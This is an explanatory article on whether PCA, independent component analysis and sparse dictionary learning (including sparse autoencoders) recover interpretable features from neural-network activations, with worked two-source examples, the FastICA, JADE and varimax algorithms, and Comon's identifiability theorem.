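# Whether higher-order decompositions give more interpretable features of neural network activations

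## Activations, linear mixing and what covariance cannot determine

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one position in the input, which in a language model is a word or piece of a word. Pythia-70M, a small language model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), has 512 numbers in its residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers mean, often by writing each activation as a sum of directions, in the hope that a single direction will stand for something a person can name.

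Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest method for picking the directions, uses only variances and covariances. Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse dictionary learning also use other properties of the distribution, such as how often a quantity is exactly zero and how extreme its rare large values are. Whether this extra information gives features closer to human categories is an empirical question, but it might, because covariance alone leaves much of the choice of directions undetermined.

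### Why researchers look past single neurons

Each number in a layer belongs to one unit, or neuron, so the obvious way to inspect a layer is one neuron at a time. A neuron would be easy to label if its value were large whenever the input mentioned the colour blue and near zero otherwise. Some neurons are like this, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. Neuron 1929 was highly active on lipstick and wild boars, and neuron 1506 fired on clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds.

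In some parts of a network, there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to have clear meanings. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the example of multiplying a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) by a random invertible matrix, and multiplying the weights that read those vectors by the inverse. The new model computes exactly what the old one did, but every coordinate means something different, so nothing singles out the original axes. The paper puts the residual stream in the same class. Inside a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, the axes do have a special status, which gives the network some incentive to line meanings up with neurons, but polysemantic neurons occur there too.

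A direction is a weighted combination of all the coordinates, and a neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

### The linear mixing model

Most direction-finding methods share an assumption about how activations come about. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, introduces it with two microphones in a room where music is playing and someone is talking. Sound adds linearly, so each microphone records a weighted sum of music and voice, with weights that depend on how close it stands to each. In symbols,

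x = As.

Here x is the observed vector, which for a neural network is the activation. The vector s holds the sources, the quantities assumed to have been mixed to produce x. The matrix A holds the mixing weights. Column i of A is the fixed direction that source i adds to the activation, scaled by that source's value. Both A and s are unknown.

Only the mixing is assumed to be linear. Whether a passage is in French is a complicated function of its words, but the linear mixing model requires only that "French", once computed, appears in the activation as some amount of one fixed direction. The residual stream is a literal sum of what the layers have written to it, but this doesn't prove the assumption, because each layer's contribution is itself a vector that may or may not be a sum of fixed directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field,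 treats linear representation as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It cites evidence that simple linear classifiers can read concepts from activations and that adding a direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour, but it also lists counterexamples.

Interpretability papers tend to use the word "feature" both for an ingredient assumed to be in the network and for what a method returns. Here, "source" means the assumed ingredient, and "feature" means a direction that a method returns, together with the number that measures how strongly it is present.

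A small case shows what mixing does to neurons. Take two sources and two neurons, with

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂.

Both neurons respond to both sources, so both are polysemantic. The columns of A are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Knowing them is enough to undo the mixing and recover, for example, s₁ = (2x₁ − x₂)/3. The weights for reading s₁, (2, −1)/3, differ from the direction along which it was written, (2, 1). The two point in the same direction when the columns of A are at right angles.

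In this case the mixing is polysemantic even though there are as many dimensions as sources, two of each. Shlens also takes A to be square and invertible, with as many sources as dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks trained on synthetic data. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were usually active, it kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but interference seldom occurs when features are rarely active.

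Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition in large models, because they can have other causes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Random starting weights can still put several features on one neuron, and training can leave them there. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the GPT-2 neurons that track a word's form were insensitive to which of the word's senses was being used. A neuron that fires on both river banks and savings banks may therefore just be detecting the word "bank".

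### Covariance, PCA and whitening

Suppose that each variable has had its mean subtracted. The covariance matrix C is then the average of xxᵀ over the data: its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries say how far each pair of coordinates rises and falls together. Suppose also that the sources are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The variance is only a convention, since doubling a source and halving its column in A changes nothing observable. Then

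C = A · average(ssᵀ) · Aᵀ = AAᵀ.

PCA factors C as UDUᵀ. The columns of U, called the principal components, are perpendicular unit vectors, and D is a diagonal matrix of the variances along them. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

For the two neurons above, each coordinate has variance 5 and the covariance between them is 4. The first principal component is (1, 1)/√2, with variance 9, and the second is (−1, 1)/√2, with variance 1. Neither lies along (2, 1) or (1, 2). PCA returns the sum and the difference of the sources because it picks the directions with the most and the least variance.

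Whitening goes one step further and rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The PCA version rotates the data onto the principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

z = D^(−1/2) Uᵀ x.

In the example, this means dividing by 3 and by 1, which gives z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and z₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2. This removes the stretching, so z differs from the true sources only by a 45-degree rotation.

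### The missing rotation

Let R be any rotation matrix, so that RRᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. If z is white, its covariance is I, and the covariance of Rz is

R I Rᵀ = RRᵀ = I.

The rotated data remain white for every R. A method that uses only means, variances and covariances (a second-order method) therefore cannot distinguish one rotation of whitened data from another. The same ambiguity exists before whitening, because A and AR give the same covariance matrix: (AR)(AR)ᵀ = AAᵀ.

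Any given covariance C has infinitely many whitening matrices, all of the form QC^(−1/2) with Q orthogonal (a rotation, possibly with a reflection). *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares five in common use. PCA whitening puts as much of the original variation as possible into the first few coordinates, which is useful for compression. ZCA whitening sets Q to the identity and keeps the new variables as close as possible to the old ones, which is useful for changing the data as little as possible. Neither is a criterion for recovering the sources.

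In the two-neuron example, ZCA whitening recovers s₁ and s₂ exactly, while PCA whitening returns the 45-degree mixture. ZCA whitening succeeds because A happens to be symmetric, and it undoes symmetric mixing of this kind. If the columns of A had been (3, 3)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, the covariance matrix would have been the same, with 5s on the diagonal and 4s off it, but PCA whitening would have recovered the sources and ZCA whitening would have left them mixed. The covariance matrix alone therefore cannot determine which of the two mixing matrices produced the data.

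The gap grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A square mixing matrix A for Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512² = 262,144 entries, but the covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has only 131,328 distinct entries. The difference, 130,816, is the number of angles needed to specify a rotation in 512 dimensions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) repeats a saying that whitening is only half of ICA, and here the covariance matrix does supply just over half of the numbers needed to determine A.

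PCA returns a definite answer on most data, which can hide the problem. Shlens writes that the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix (the columns of U) are unique up to their order. Apart from sign, this is true when all the variances in D differ. If two variances are equal, any two perpendicular axes in the plane of their eigenvectors work equally well, and the pair a computer returns depends on the algorithm. In whitened data all the variances are equal, so any full set of perpendicular axes works. When the variances differ, the axes are well defined, but they match the sources only if the columns of A are perpendicular to one another and differ in length. There is no obvious reason why training a network would produce such columns for every source.

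### Two sources that are usually silent

Let the sources s₁ and s₂ be independent, with each zero 95% of the time and otherwise +√20 or −√20 with equal chance. Each has variance 0.05 × 20 = 1, and independence makes their covariance 0, so their covariance matrix is the identity.

Rotate them by 45 degrees to get the z₁ and z₂ of the whitened example. The variance of z₁ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the same sum gives 1 for z₂. Their covariance is the average of (s₁ + s₂)(s₂ − s₁)/2, which is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The covariance matrix is again the identity. The data themselves look quite different:

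| Which sources are active | Probability | Source coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | both 0 | both 0 |
| Exactly one | 9.5% | one is ±4.47, the other 0 | both are ±3.16 |
| Both | 0.25% | both are ±4.47 | one is ±6.32, the other 0 |

On a scatterplot, almost every nonzero point lies on the axes in the source coordinates and on the diagonals in the rotated coordinates. The rotated coordinates are uncorrelated but far from independent. z₂ is nonzero 9.6% of the time overall, and 98.7% of the time when z₁ is nonzero. The second source is nonzero 5% of the time, both overall and when the first is nonzero. The covariance matrix shows none of this structure.

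Skewness and excess kurtosis describe some of it. Skewness is the average cube of a variable after it has been centred and scaled to variance 1. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when the long tail is on the high side. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same standardised variable, minus 3. Subtracting 3 makes it zero for a Gaussian (the bell curve), and heavy tails make it positive. Each source in the example has skewness 0, because plus and minus are equally likely, and excess kurtosis 0.05 × 400 − 3 = 17. A source that was silent just as often but could only switch on in the positive direction would have a skewness of about 4.1.

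*Blind Source Separation* (2016) notes that the mean and covariance describe a Gaussian signal completely. If the sources were Gaussian, no other statistic could find the rotation that covariance leaves undetermined.

Language-model activations seem to have structure beyond covariance. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) projected a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base onto different kinds of direction and computed the excess kurtosis of each projection. Projections onto random directions were close to Gaussian. Projections onto ICA directions were the least Gaussian, partly because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. Projections onto directions from publicly released sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions at a time, were also clearly less Gaussian than random ones. This is stronger evidence, because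 sparse autoencoders are not trained to maximize kurtosis. For word embeddings, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, also attribute the useful structure left after whitening to the third and higher moments.

### Recovering sources and recognising them

Even if a method found the right rotation and so recovered the sources, people might not recognise those sources as categories. In a simulation, recovery can be checked directly, because whoever wrote it knows s. In a language model nobody knows s, and the existence of s is itself an assumption. Recognition is easier to test, since one can show people the inputs on which a feature is active and ask what they have in common. The result does not show whether the method recovered the sources, although it is easy to read it that way.

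The answers can differ in both directions. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, so a perfectly recovered source might look like noise to a reader. Conversely, if one source tracked cats and the other dogs, a feature that added them would be a mixture, but most people would readily label it "pets". *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a similar example to show that whether a unit has a single meaning depends on the level of description. A unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the categories are classes such as mammals, and two if they are species.

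*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared units recovered from language models, including Gemma2-2B, with sememes, which are small units of meaning defined by people. Near one-to-one matches were rare. Reproducing one sememe more often took several recovered units, and more complex sememes tended to need more of them. The method may have split the true sources into pieces, but it may equally have found them, in which case the network's own units are finer than the human ones.

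## How independent component analysis chooses its directions

Whitening recovers the sources only up to an unknown rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses that rotation using information in the distribution beyond the covariances. Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994) defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation that minimises the statistical dependence between the components of a random vector. PCA removes correlation, the part of dependence that covariances measure, and ICA also minimises the rest.

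Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Centre the data by subtracting the average activation from every activation.
2. Whiten the data.
3. Rotate the whitened data until the coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible.

After whitening, the remaining mixing matrix must be a rotation (possibly with a reflection), so the algorithm only has to search over rotations. Analysts often drop the directions of least variance while whitening, which can reduce noise and overfitting.

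The last step looks for non-Gaussian coordinates as a way to find independent ones. The two properties are linked because of how mixing changes a distribution.

### Independence is stronger than zero correlation

Two variables are independent if knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. Formally, their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities: p(y₁, y₂) = p₁(y₁)p₂(y₂). It follows that for any functions h₁ and h₂,

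average(h₁(y₁)h₂(y₂)) = average(h₁(y₁)) × average(h₂(y₂)).

For centred variables, zero correlation means that this equation holds when h₁(y) = h₂(y) = y. It can still fail for other functions. In the earlier example of two sources that are usually silent, the rotated coordinates z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. If they were independent, the average of z₁²z₂² would be 1 × 1 = 1. It is 9.5, because when one coordinate is active, the other nearly always is too.

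### Mixtures are closer to Gaussian than their sources

Hyvärinen and Oja motivate the search for directions with the central limit theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, the sum of many independent variables approaches a Gaussian distribution. Projecting the data onto any direction gives a weighted sum of the sources. A sum of even two independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than either of them, so a projection should be least Gaussian when it contains only one source.

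This is a heuristic, since the central limit theorem is about the limit as the number of terms goes to infinity. For finite sums, Cramér proved in 1936 that a sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if every variable in it is Gaussian. Mixing non-Gaussian sources therefore pushes the result towards a Gaussian but never makes it exactly Gaussian. *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation* (Pavan and Miranda, 2018) presents both theorems together.

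Excess kurtosis makes the argument precise for the two-source example. For independent variables of mean zero, Hyvärinen and Oja define kurtosis as average(y⁴) − 3(average(y²))², which equals excess kurtosis when the variance is 1. This quantity adds up across independent variables, and multiplying a variable by a constant c multiplies it by c⁴. A projection at angle t from the first source axis is

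y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t,

which has variance cos²t + sin²t = 1 at every angle. Each source has excess kurtosis 17, so the projection has excess kurtosis

17(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

| Angle from the first source axis | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 17 | 14.9 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 17 |

The value at 45° also follows directly from the probabilities. The projection is ±3.16 with probability 9.5%, when exactly one source is active, and ±6.32 with probability 0.125%, when both are active with the same sign. The average fourth power is 0.095 × 100 + 0.00125 × 1,600 = 11.5, and subtracting 3 gives 8.5.

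The maxima are on the source axes. Two sources give four maxima around the full circle, at s₁, s₂, −s₁ and −s₂, and n sources give 2n.

PCA whitening recovered the sources from one of the two earlier mixing matrices but left a 45-degree mixture for the other. A search for the highest excess kurtosis would leave the recovered sources unchanged and rotate the mixture by 45 degrees. It would therefore recover the sources in both cases, which covariance could not do.

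The contrast is sharper in high dimensions. A projection that weighted 512 such sources equally would have excess kurtosis 17/512, or about 0.03, making it very hard to tell from a Gaussian. If activations were mixtures of many strongly non-Gaussian sources, we would therefore expect random projections to be nearly Gaussian, as Liu and Han found in language models.

Non-Gaussian sources can have light tails as well as heavy ones. A uniform distribution has excess kurtosis −1.2, so ICA methods based on kurtosis usually maximise the absolute value of excess kurtosis. This still misses some non-Gaussian sources. For example, a source that is zero two-thirds of the time and otherwise ±√3 with equal probability has variance 1 and average fourth power 3, so its excess kurtosis is 0, the same as a Gaussian's, even though it takes only three values.

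### Mutual information and negentropy

Mutual information gives a more general reason for looking at non-Gaussianity. It depends on entropy, which measures how unpredictable a variable is, or roughly how many bits it takes on average to encode its value. The mutual information of several variables is

I(y₁, …, yₙ) = H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ) − H(y₁, …, yₙ),

where H is entropy. It is the number of bits saved by encoding the variables together instead of separately, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

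In the two-source example, each source has an entropy of about 0.34 bits and the pair has about 0.67, so encoding the sources together saves no bits. After the rotation, each coordinate has an entropy of about 0.56 bits. The rotation can be undone, so the pair's entropy is still about 0.67 bits. The mutual information of the rotated coordinates is therefore 0.56 + 0.56 − 0.67 ≈ 0.45 bits.

The same thing happens with continuous variables. Rotating them leaves their joint entropy unchanged, so the only way to reduce mutual information is to reduce the entropies of the individual coordinates. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Negentropy is the amount by which a variable falls short of that maximum:

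J(y) = H(Gaussian with the same variance) − H(y).

For whitened data, this gives

I(y₁, …, yₙ) = constant − (J(y₁) + … + J(yₙ)).

The rotation that makes the coordinates most independent is therefore the one that maximizes their total negentropy, whether or not the linear mixing model is true.

Whitening the data first is convenient but not necessary. *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* drops the requirement that the components be exactly uncorrelated, and shows that under linear transformations their mutual information splits into a correlation term and a non-Gaussianity term. Whitening sets the correlation term to zero, so the search only has to deal with the non-Gaussianity term.

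### The log-cosh contrast

Negentropy is hard to compute from data because it requires an estimate of the whole distribution. Kurtosis is easy to compute, but it uses fourth powers, so extreme values affect it strongly. If one of 10,000 standardised values is a measurement error of 20, it adds 20⁴/10,000 = 16 to the estimated kurtosis, almost as much as the true excess kurtosis of a source in the example.

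A common compromise is to choose a function G that grows more slowly, and to compare its average with the average for a standard Gaussian variable ν:

J(y) ≈ constant × (average(G(y)) − average(G(ν)))².

The usual choice is G(u) = log cosh u, which is about u²/2 near zero but grows linearly for large values, where it is about |u| − 0.69. The same erroneous value of 20 would change the average by only about 0.002.

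Log-cosh still separates the source axes from their mixtures. Its average is 0.37 for a Gaussian, 0.24 for the 45-degree mixture and 0.19 for a source, so the source is again the furthest from Gaussian. The source with zero excess kurtosis averages 0.36, so log-cosh can only just distinguish it from a Gaussian. Hyvärinen's *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* shows that almost any error function can serve as the basis for such a contrast, so analysts can pick one that is robust to outliers.

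### The FastICA algorithm

FastICA is a widely used algorithm for finding these directions. It starts with a random unit vector w in the whitened space and repeats two operations:

w⁺ = average(z g(wᵀz)) − average(g′(wᵀz)) w

w = w⁺/‖w⁺‖

Here z is a whitened activation, wᵀz is its projection onto w, and g is the derivative of G. For log-cosh, g(u) = tanh u and g′(u) = 1 − tanh²u. The second operation rescales the vector to length 1. The algorithm stops when w no longer changes, except possibly in sign. Hyvärinen and Oja derive the update as an approximate Newton's method, so it has no step size to tune.

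The update is easier to understand with g(u) = u³, which corresponds to using kurtosis. In the two-source example, if the current projection contains an amount a of s₁ and b of s₂, one update replaces them with 17a³ and 17b³ before the rescaling. Cubing increases the ratio of the larger amount to the smaller. If w starts 30 degrees from the first source axis, it is 10.9 degrees away after one update, 0.4 after two and less than 0.0001 after three. If w starts at exactly 45 degrees, it stays there because a and b remain equal, but even the slightest deviation would grow.

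This finds only one direction, and running it again might find the same one. One solution is to find the directions one at a time, each time subtracting from w its projections onto the directions already found. Another is to update all the directions in parallel and make them orthogonal again after each round by replacing W, the matrix whose rows are the directions, with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W. The parallel version treats all the directions equally. Liu and Han used it with the log-cosh contrast and made changes required for language-model activations.

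### JADE and varimax

FastICA works with projections onto one direction at a time, even when it updates many of them in parallel. JADE, which Cardoso and Souloumiac introduced in 1993, looks at how coordinates vary together at fourth order. For whitened data with symmetric distributions, one fourth-order cross-cumulant is

average(z₁²z₂²) − 1.

This is 0 if the coordinates are independent. In the two-source example, it is 0 on the source axes and 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 at 45 degrees to them.

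With n coordinates, there are many such quantities, which can be arranged into a set of matrices. If the mixing model holds, one rotation makes every matrix in the set diagonal, and that rotation recovers the sources. With real data no rotation does this exactly, so JADE looks for the one that brings the whole set closest to diagonal, which is called joint diagonalisation. One matrix is often not enough, because if two sources have the same kurtosis, it can have two equal eigenvalues, and then any perpendicular axes in the plane of the corresponding eigenvectors diagonalise it equally well. PCA has the same problem when two variances are equal. Using many matrices removes the ambiguity, because the two sources can have different eigenvalues in other matrices.

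Varimax is older than ICA and comes from psychology, where researchers used it to rotate the factors they had extracted from test scores, hoping to get factors such as "linguistic intelligence". Statisticians objected that the choice of rotation was arbitrary, and in 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that every rotation fits equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Textbooks repeated this result while also reporting that rotation often made factors easier to interpret. Rohe and Zeng (2020) explain the discrepancy in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* by pointing out that the objection assumes Gaussian factors, whereas many datasets have non-Gaussian factors.

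For each component, varimax computes

average(y⁴) − (average(y²))²

and chooses the rotation that makes the total largest. In whitened data every average(y²) is 1, so this is the same as maximising total kurtosis. The total excess kurtosis in the two-source example is 34 on the source axes and 17 at 45 degrees, so varimax recovers the sources.

Rohe and Zeng prove that, given unlimited data, varimax recovers the sources up to order and sign if the samples are independent draws from one distribution, the sources are independent of one another, and every source has positive excess kurtosis. The last condition matters because varimax maximises excess kurtosis rather than its absolute value. Two uniform sources each have excess kurtosis −1.2, but their 45-degree mixtures have −0.6, so varimax would choose the mixtures.

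Sufficiently sparse sources meet the condition. Rohe and Zeng show that any variable with a finite fourth moment that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has positive excess kurtosis. They connect this result to the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone's advice from the 1940s to plot pairs of factors against each other and look for streaks of points running out from the origin. In a dataset of 300,000 New York Times articles, plots of the principal components showed such streaks at an angle to the axes, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes.

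The guarantee assumes that the number of sources and their distributions stay fixed as the sample grows. A layer of a language model has hundreds of dimensions, and some of its sources might be only slightly non-Gaussian. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) derives conditions under which varimax works or fails as the number of factors grows or their excess kurtosis shrinks towards zero, but does not determine the exact boundary between the two.

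### Reading and writing directions

An ICA component has two vectors in activation space. The reading vector gives the weights for computing the component's value, which is how strongly it is present in an activation. The writing vector is what the component adds to the activation when that value rises by 1.

In Liu and Han's terms, the reading map is R = WK, where K is the whitening matrix and W is the rotation that ICA finds. Each row of R is a reading vector. The writing map D is the pseudo-inverse of R, which is the ordinary inverse if no dimensions were dropped, and each column of D is a writing vector. In whitened space, a component's two vectors are the same because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose. Undoing the whitening makes them differ, so that a reading vector r has the matching writing vector Cr, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations.

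In the two-neuron example, s₁ has the reading vector (2, −1)/3 and the writing vector (2, 1). Using one in place of the other causes errors. Reading with (2, 1) gives 2x₁ + x₂ = 5s₁ + 4s₂, which is an almost equal mixture of the sources. Adding the reading vector to an activation raises s₁ by 5/9 but also lowers s₂ by 4/9. Adding the writing vector raises s₁ by 1 and leaves s₂ unchanged.

Liu and Han use the reading map to find the text that most activates a component. They use the writing map to change a model's activations and to compare components with the directions in sparse autoencoders. The cosine similarity between one method's reading vector and another's writing vector could be low even if both methods had found the same source.

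### Comon's identifiability theorem

Pavan and Miranda recount that engineers were separating mixed signals in the 1980s without a rigorous explanation of why their methods worked. Comon supplied one by applying a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich had published independently in 1953. His result applies to data of the form x = As under these conditions:

- The mixing matrix A is square and invertible.
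- The sources are mutually independent.
- At most one source is Gaussian.

If these hold, and an invertible linear transformation of x has independent components, then each component is a single source multiplied by a constant.

Most of the proof follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. A non-Gaussian source can therefore appear in only one of the recovered components. Two non-Gaussian sources can't share a component, because that would leave too few sources for the other components and the transformation would not be invertible. Each non-Gaussian source therefore has its own component. That leaves at most one Gaussian source, which must supply the remaining component. If it also appeared in another component, the two components would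 be correlated, so they would not be independent.

With two or more Gaussian sources the last step fails, because rotating two independent Gaussians of equal variance gives another independent pair.

Mutual independence is a stronger condition than independence between every pair. Suppose separate fair coin flips decide whether each of two sources is on, and a third source is on exactly when one of them is on and the other is off. Any two of the three are independent of each other, but together those two determine the third. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) shows that a weaker condition than independence can sometimes be enough to identify the mixing, but then it is not enough for the sources to be non-Gaussian.

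Even when every condition holds, some things remain undetermined:

- **Order.** The sources can be listed in any order. PCA ranks its components by variance, but ICA has no built-in ranking.
- **Scale.** The variance of each source is still only a convention.
- **Sign.** Flipping the signs of a source and its column leaves the data unchanged. A feature for French text might therefore be strongly negative on French. Rohe and Zeng choose each sign so that the skewness is positive, which puts the longer tail on the positive side.

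*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) also includes a constant shift among the things the model leaves undetermined, since adding a fixed amount to a source can be offset elsewhere in the model. Centring removes this ambiguity.

The theorem concerns the exact distribution of x, but in practice there is only a sample. It also provides no way to check whether its conditions hold, and FastICA can return directions for data that no linear mixing process produced. Hyvärinen and Oja note that these are then the directions found by projection pursuit, an older technique that looks for unusually non-Gaussian projections of a dataset without assuming any sources. Such directions may still be useful, but the theorem gives no reason to treat them as the data's underlying sources. The theorem also requires A to be square, which excludes superposition, where there are more sources than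 dimensions.

The theorem guarantees recovery of the sources, but because none of its conditions involves human categories, the sources may not mean anything to people. How easily people can name them depends on what they already know about the process that produced the data.

Hyvärinen and Oja describe an experiment by Vigário and colleagues in which 122 sensors recorded magnetic signals from a person's head. The person blinked, moved their eyes and clenched their teeth, and the researchers placed a digital watch a metre away. ICA produced separate components for the eye movements, the blinks, the heartbeat and the watch. The researchers could identify these components because they knew the causes were present and had physical grounds for treating those causes as separate processes.

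A second application used weekly cash flow data from 40 shops in one retail chain over 140 weeks. Some components followed Christmas and the summer holidays, which made them easy to name. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest that another reflects the chain's position relative to its competitors, but add that other interpretations are possible.

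## How sparse dictionary learning works and how it relates to independent component analysis

ICA returns at most as many components as the activation has dimensions, so it cannot find all the features of a network that stores more features than that. Sparse dictionary learning removes this limit. It looks for a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each activation is a sum of only a few of them. The dictionary can be overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the activation has dimensions.

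### The sparse coding objective

Let the columns of a matrix D be the dictionary's directions, and let the vector a hold the codes, which say how much of each direction an activation x contains. Sparse coding minimises

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁,

averaged over the data. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction Da. The second is the L1 penalty, in which ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the codes. The number λ sets how much error the method will accept in exchange for smaller codes.

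*Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) describes an algorithm that Olshausen and David Field had developed for natural images. The algorithm has two nested steps. For each image, it holds the dictionary fixed and finds the codes that minimise the objective. It then adjusts the dictionary to reduce the average remaining error over many images.

A dictionary with a single direction of length 1 shows why the L1 penalty produces zeros. If the activation is t times that direction, with t positive, the best code is t − λ/2 when t is larger than λ/2, and exactly 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.2, the code is 0.9 for t = 1 and 0 for t = 0.05. A squared penalty, λa², would give t/(1 + λ), which is smaller than t but never zero. The L1 penalty also makes the nonzero codes too small, which is called shrinkage.

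Doubling the length of a direction and halving its code leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty on that code, so minimizing the objective would make the directions grow without limit. Sparse coding prevents this by fixing the length of every direction, usually at 1.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation, which is slow when there are hundreds of millions of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead trains a small network to estimate the codes in one pass. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the encoder computes the codes c and the decoder turns them into a reconstruction x̂:

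c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a code is either zero or positive. Each row of M is a direction of length 1, and b is a list of learned offsets. A negative offset acts as a threshold that a reading must exceed before the feature counts as active. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁,

which is the sparse coding objective with α in place of λ. The number of features is a chosen multiple of the number of dimensions. A multiple of 2 gives 1,024 features for the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M's residual stream.

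Because M appears in both the encoder and the decoder, each feature has the same reading and writing vector. In ICA the two differ unless the writing vectors are perpendicular. In the earlier two-neuron example, the unit writing vectors (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5 have a dot product of 0.8, so with shared weights, an activation containing only the first source would give readings of 1 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second. Sharing weights is a better approximation when the writing vectors are close to perpendicular. Cunningham and colleagues found that sharing weights did not hurt performance on the residual stream but somewhat reduced it inside the layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron. Many other SAEs learn separate encoder and decoder weights.

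O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16,896 features on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small. On average, about 36 features were active at a time.

Several common variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity or how it organises the dictionary:

- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest codes for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty and avoids shrinkage.
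- A JumpReLU SAE sets codes below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.
- A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so that a small first group of features must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, which encourages that group to be general.

### How the L1 penalty leads to ICA

Sparse coding and ICA look like different procedures, but Olshausen showed that both can be derived from one probabilistic model. Suppose that

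x = Da + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate. Suppose also that the codes are independent and that each has a Laplace distribution, with density (β/2)exp(−β|a|). This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. The negative logarithm of the joint probability of x and a is then

‖x − Da‖²/(2σ²) + β‖a‖₁ + constant.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the sparse coding objective, with λ = 2σ²β. The L1 penalty therefore corresponds to assuming that the sources are independent and heavy-tailed.

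To find the most probable dictionary, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the codes that could have produced each activation. With more directions than dimensions this is intractable, so sparse coding uses only the single most probable code. ICA makes the calculation tractable in a different way, by assuming that there is no noise and that D is square and invertible. Only one code can then produce a given activation:

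a = Wx, where W = D⁻¹.

The codes are now a linear function of the data. The standard formula for the density of a linearly transformed variable gives

log p(x) = log|det W| − β(|w₁·x| + … + |wₙ·x|) + constant,

where wᵢ is row i of W. This is the log-likelihood that ICA maximises when it assumes Laplace sources. The middle term is β times the L1 penalty with its sign reversed.

The determinant term keeps ICA from shrinking the codes toward zero just by scaling down W. Halving W would halve every code, but it would also lower log|det W| by n log 2. Sparse coding prevents the same shrinkage by fixing the lengths of the dictionary vectors, which is an extra rule, whereas the determinant term follows from ICA's probability model.

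The determinant term in ICA and the length constraint in sparse dictionary learning are not equivalent in general. If two of the dictionary's directions are nearly parallel, they usually need large codes that partly cancel each other, which raises the L1 penalty in both methods. ICA's determinant term counteracts this increase, because |det W| = 1/|det D| grows as the directions come together. The length constraint has no such effect. If the data are white and W must be a rotation, both methods give the rotation with the smallest average L1 penalty, because the determinant is always 1 or −1 and every direction has length 1.

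In the earlier example of two sources that are usually silent, the average penalty is 0.45 when the directions lie along the source axes and 0.62 when they are at 45 degrees to them. Minimising the penalty therefore recovers the sources, as maximising excess kurtosis did.

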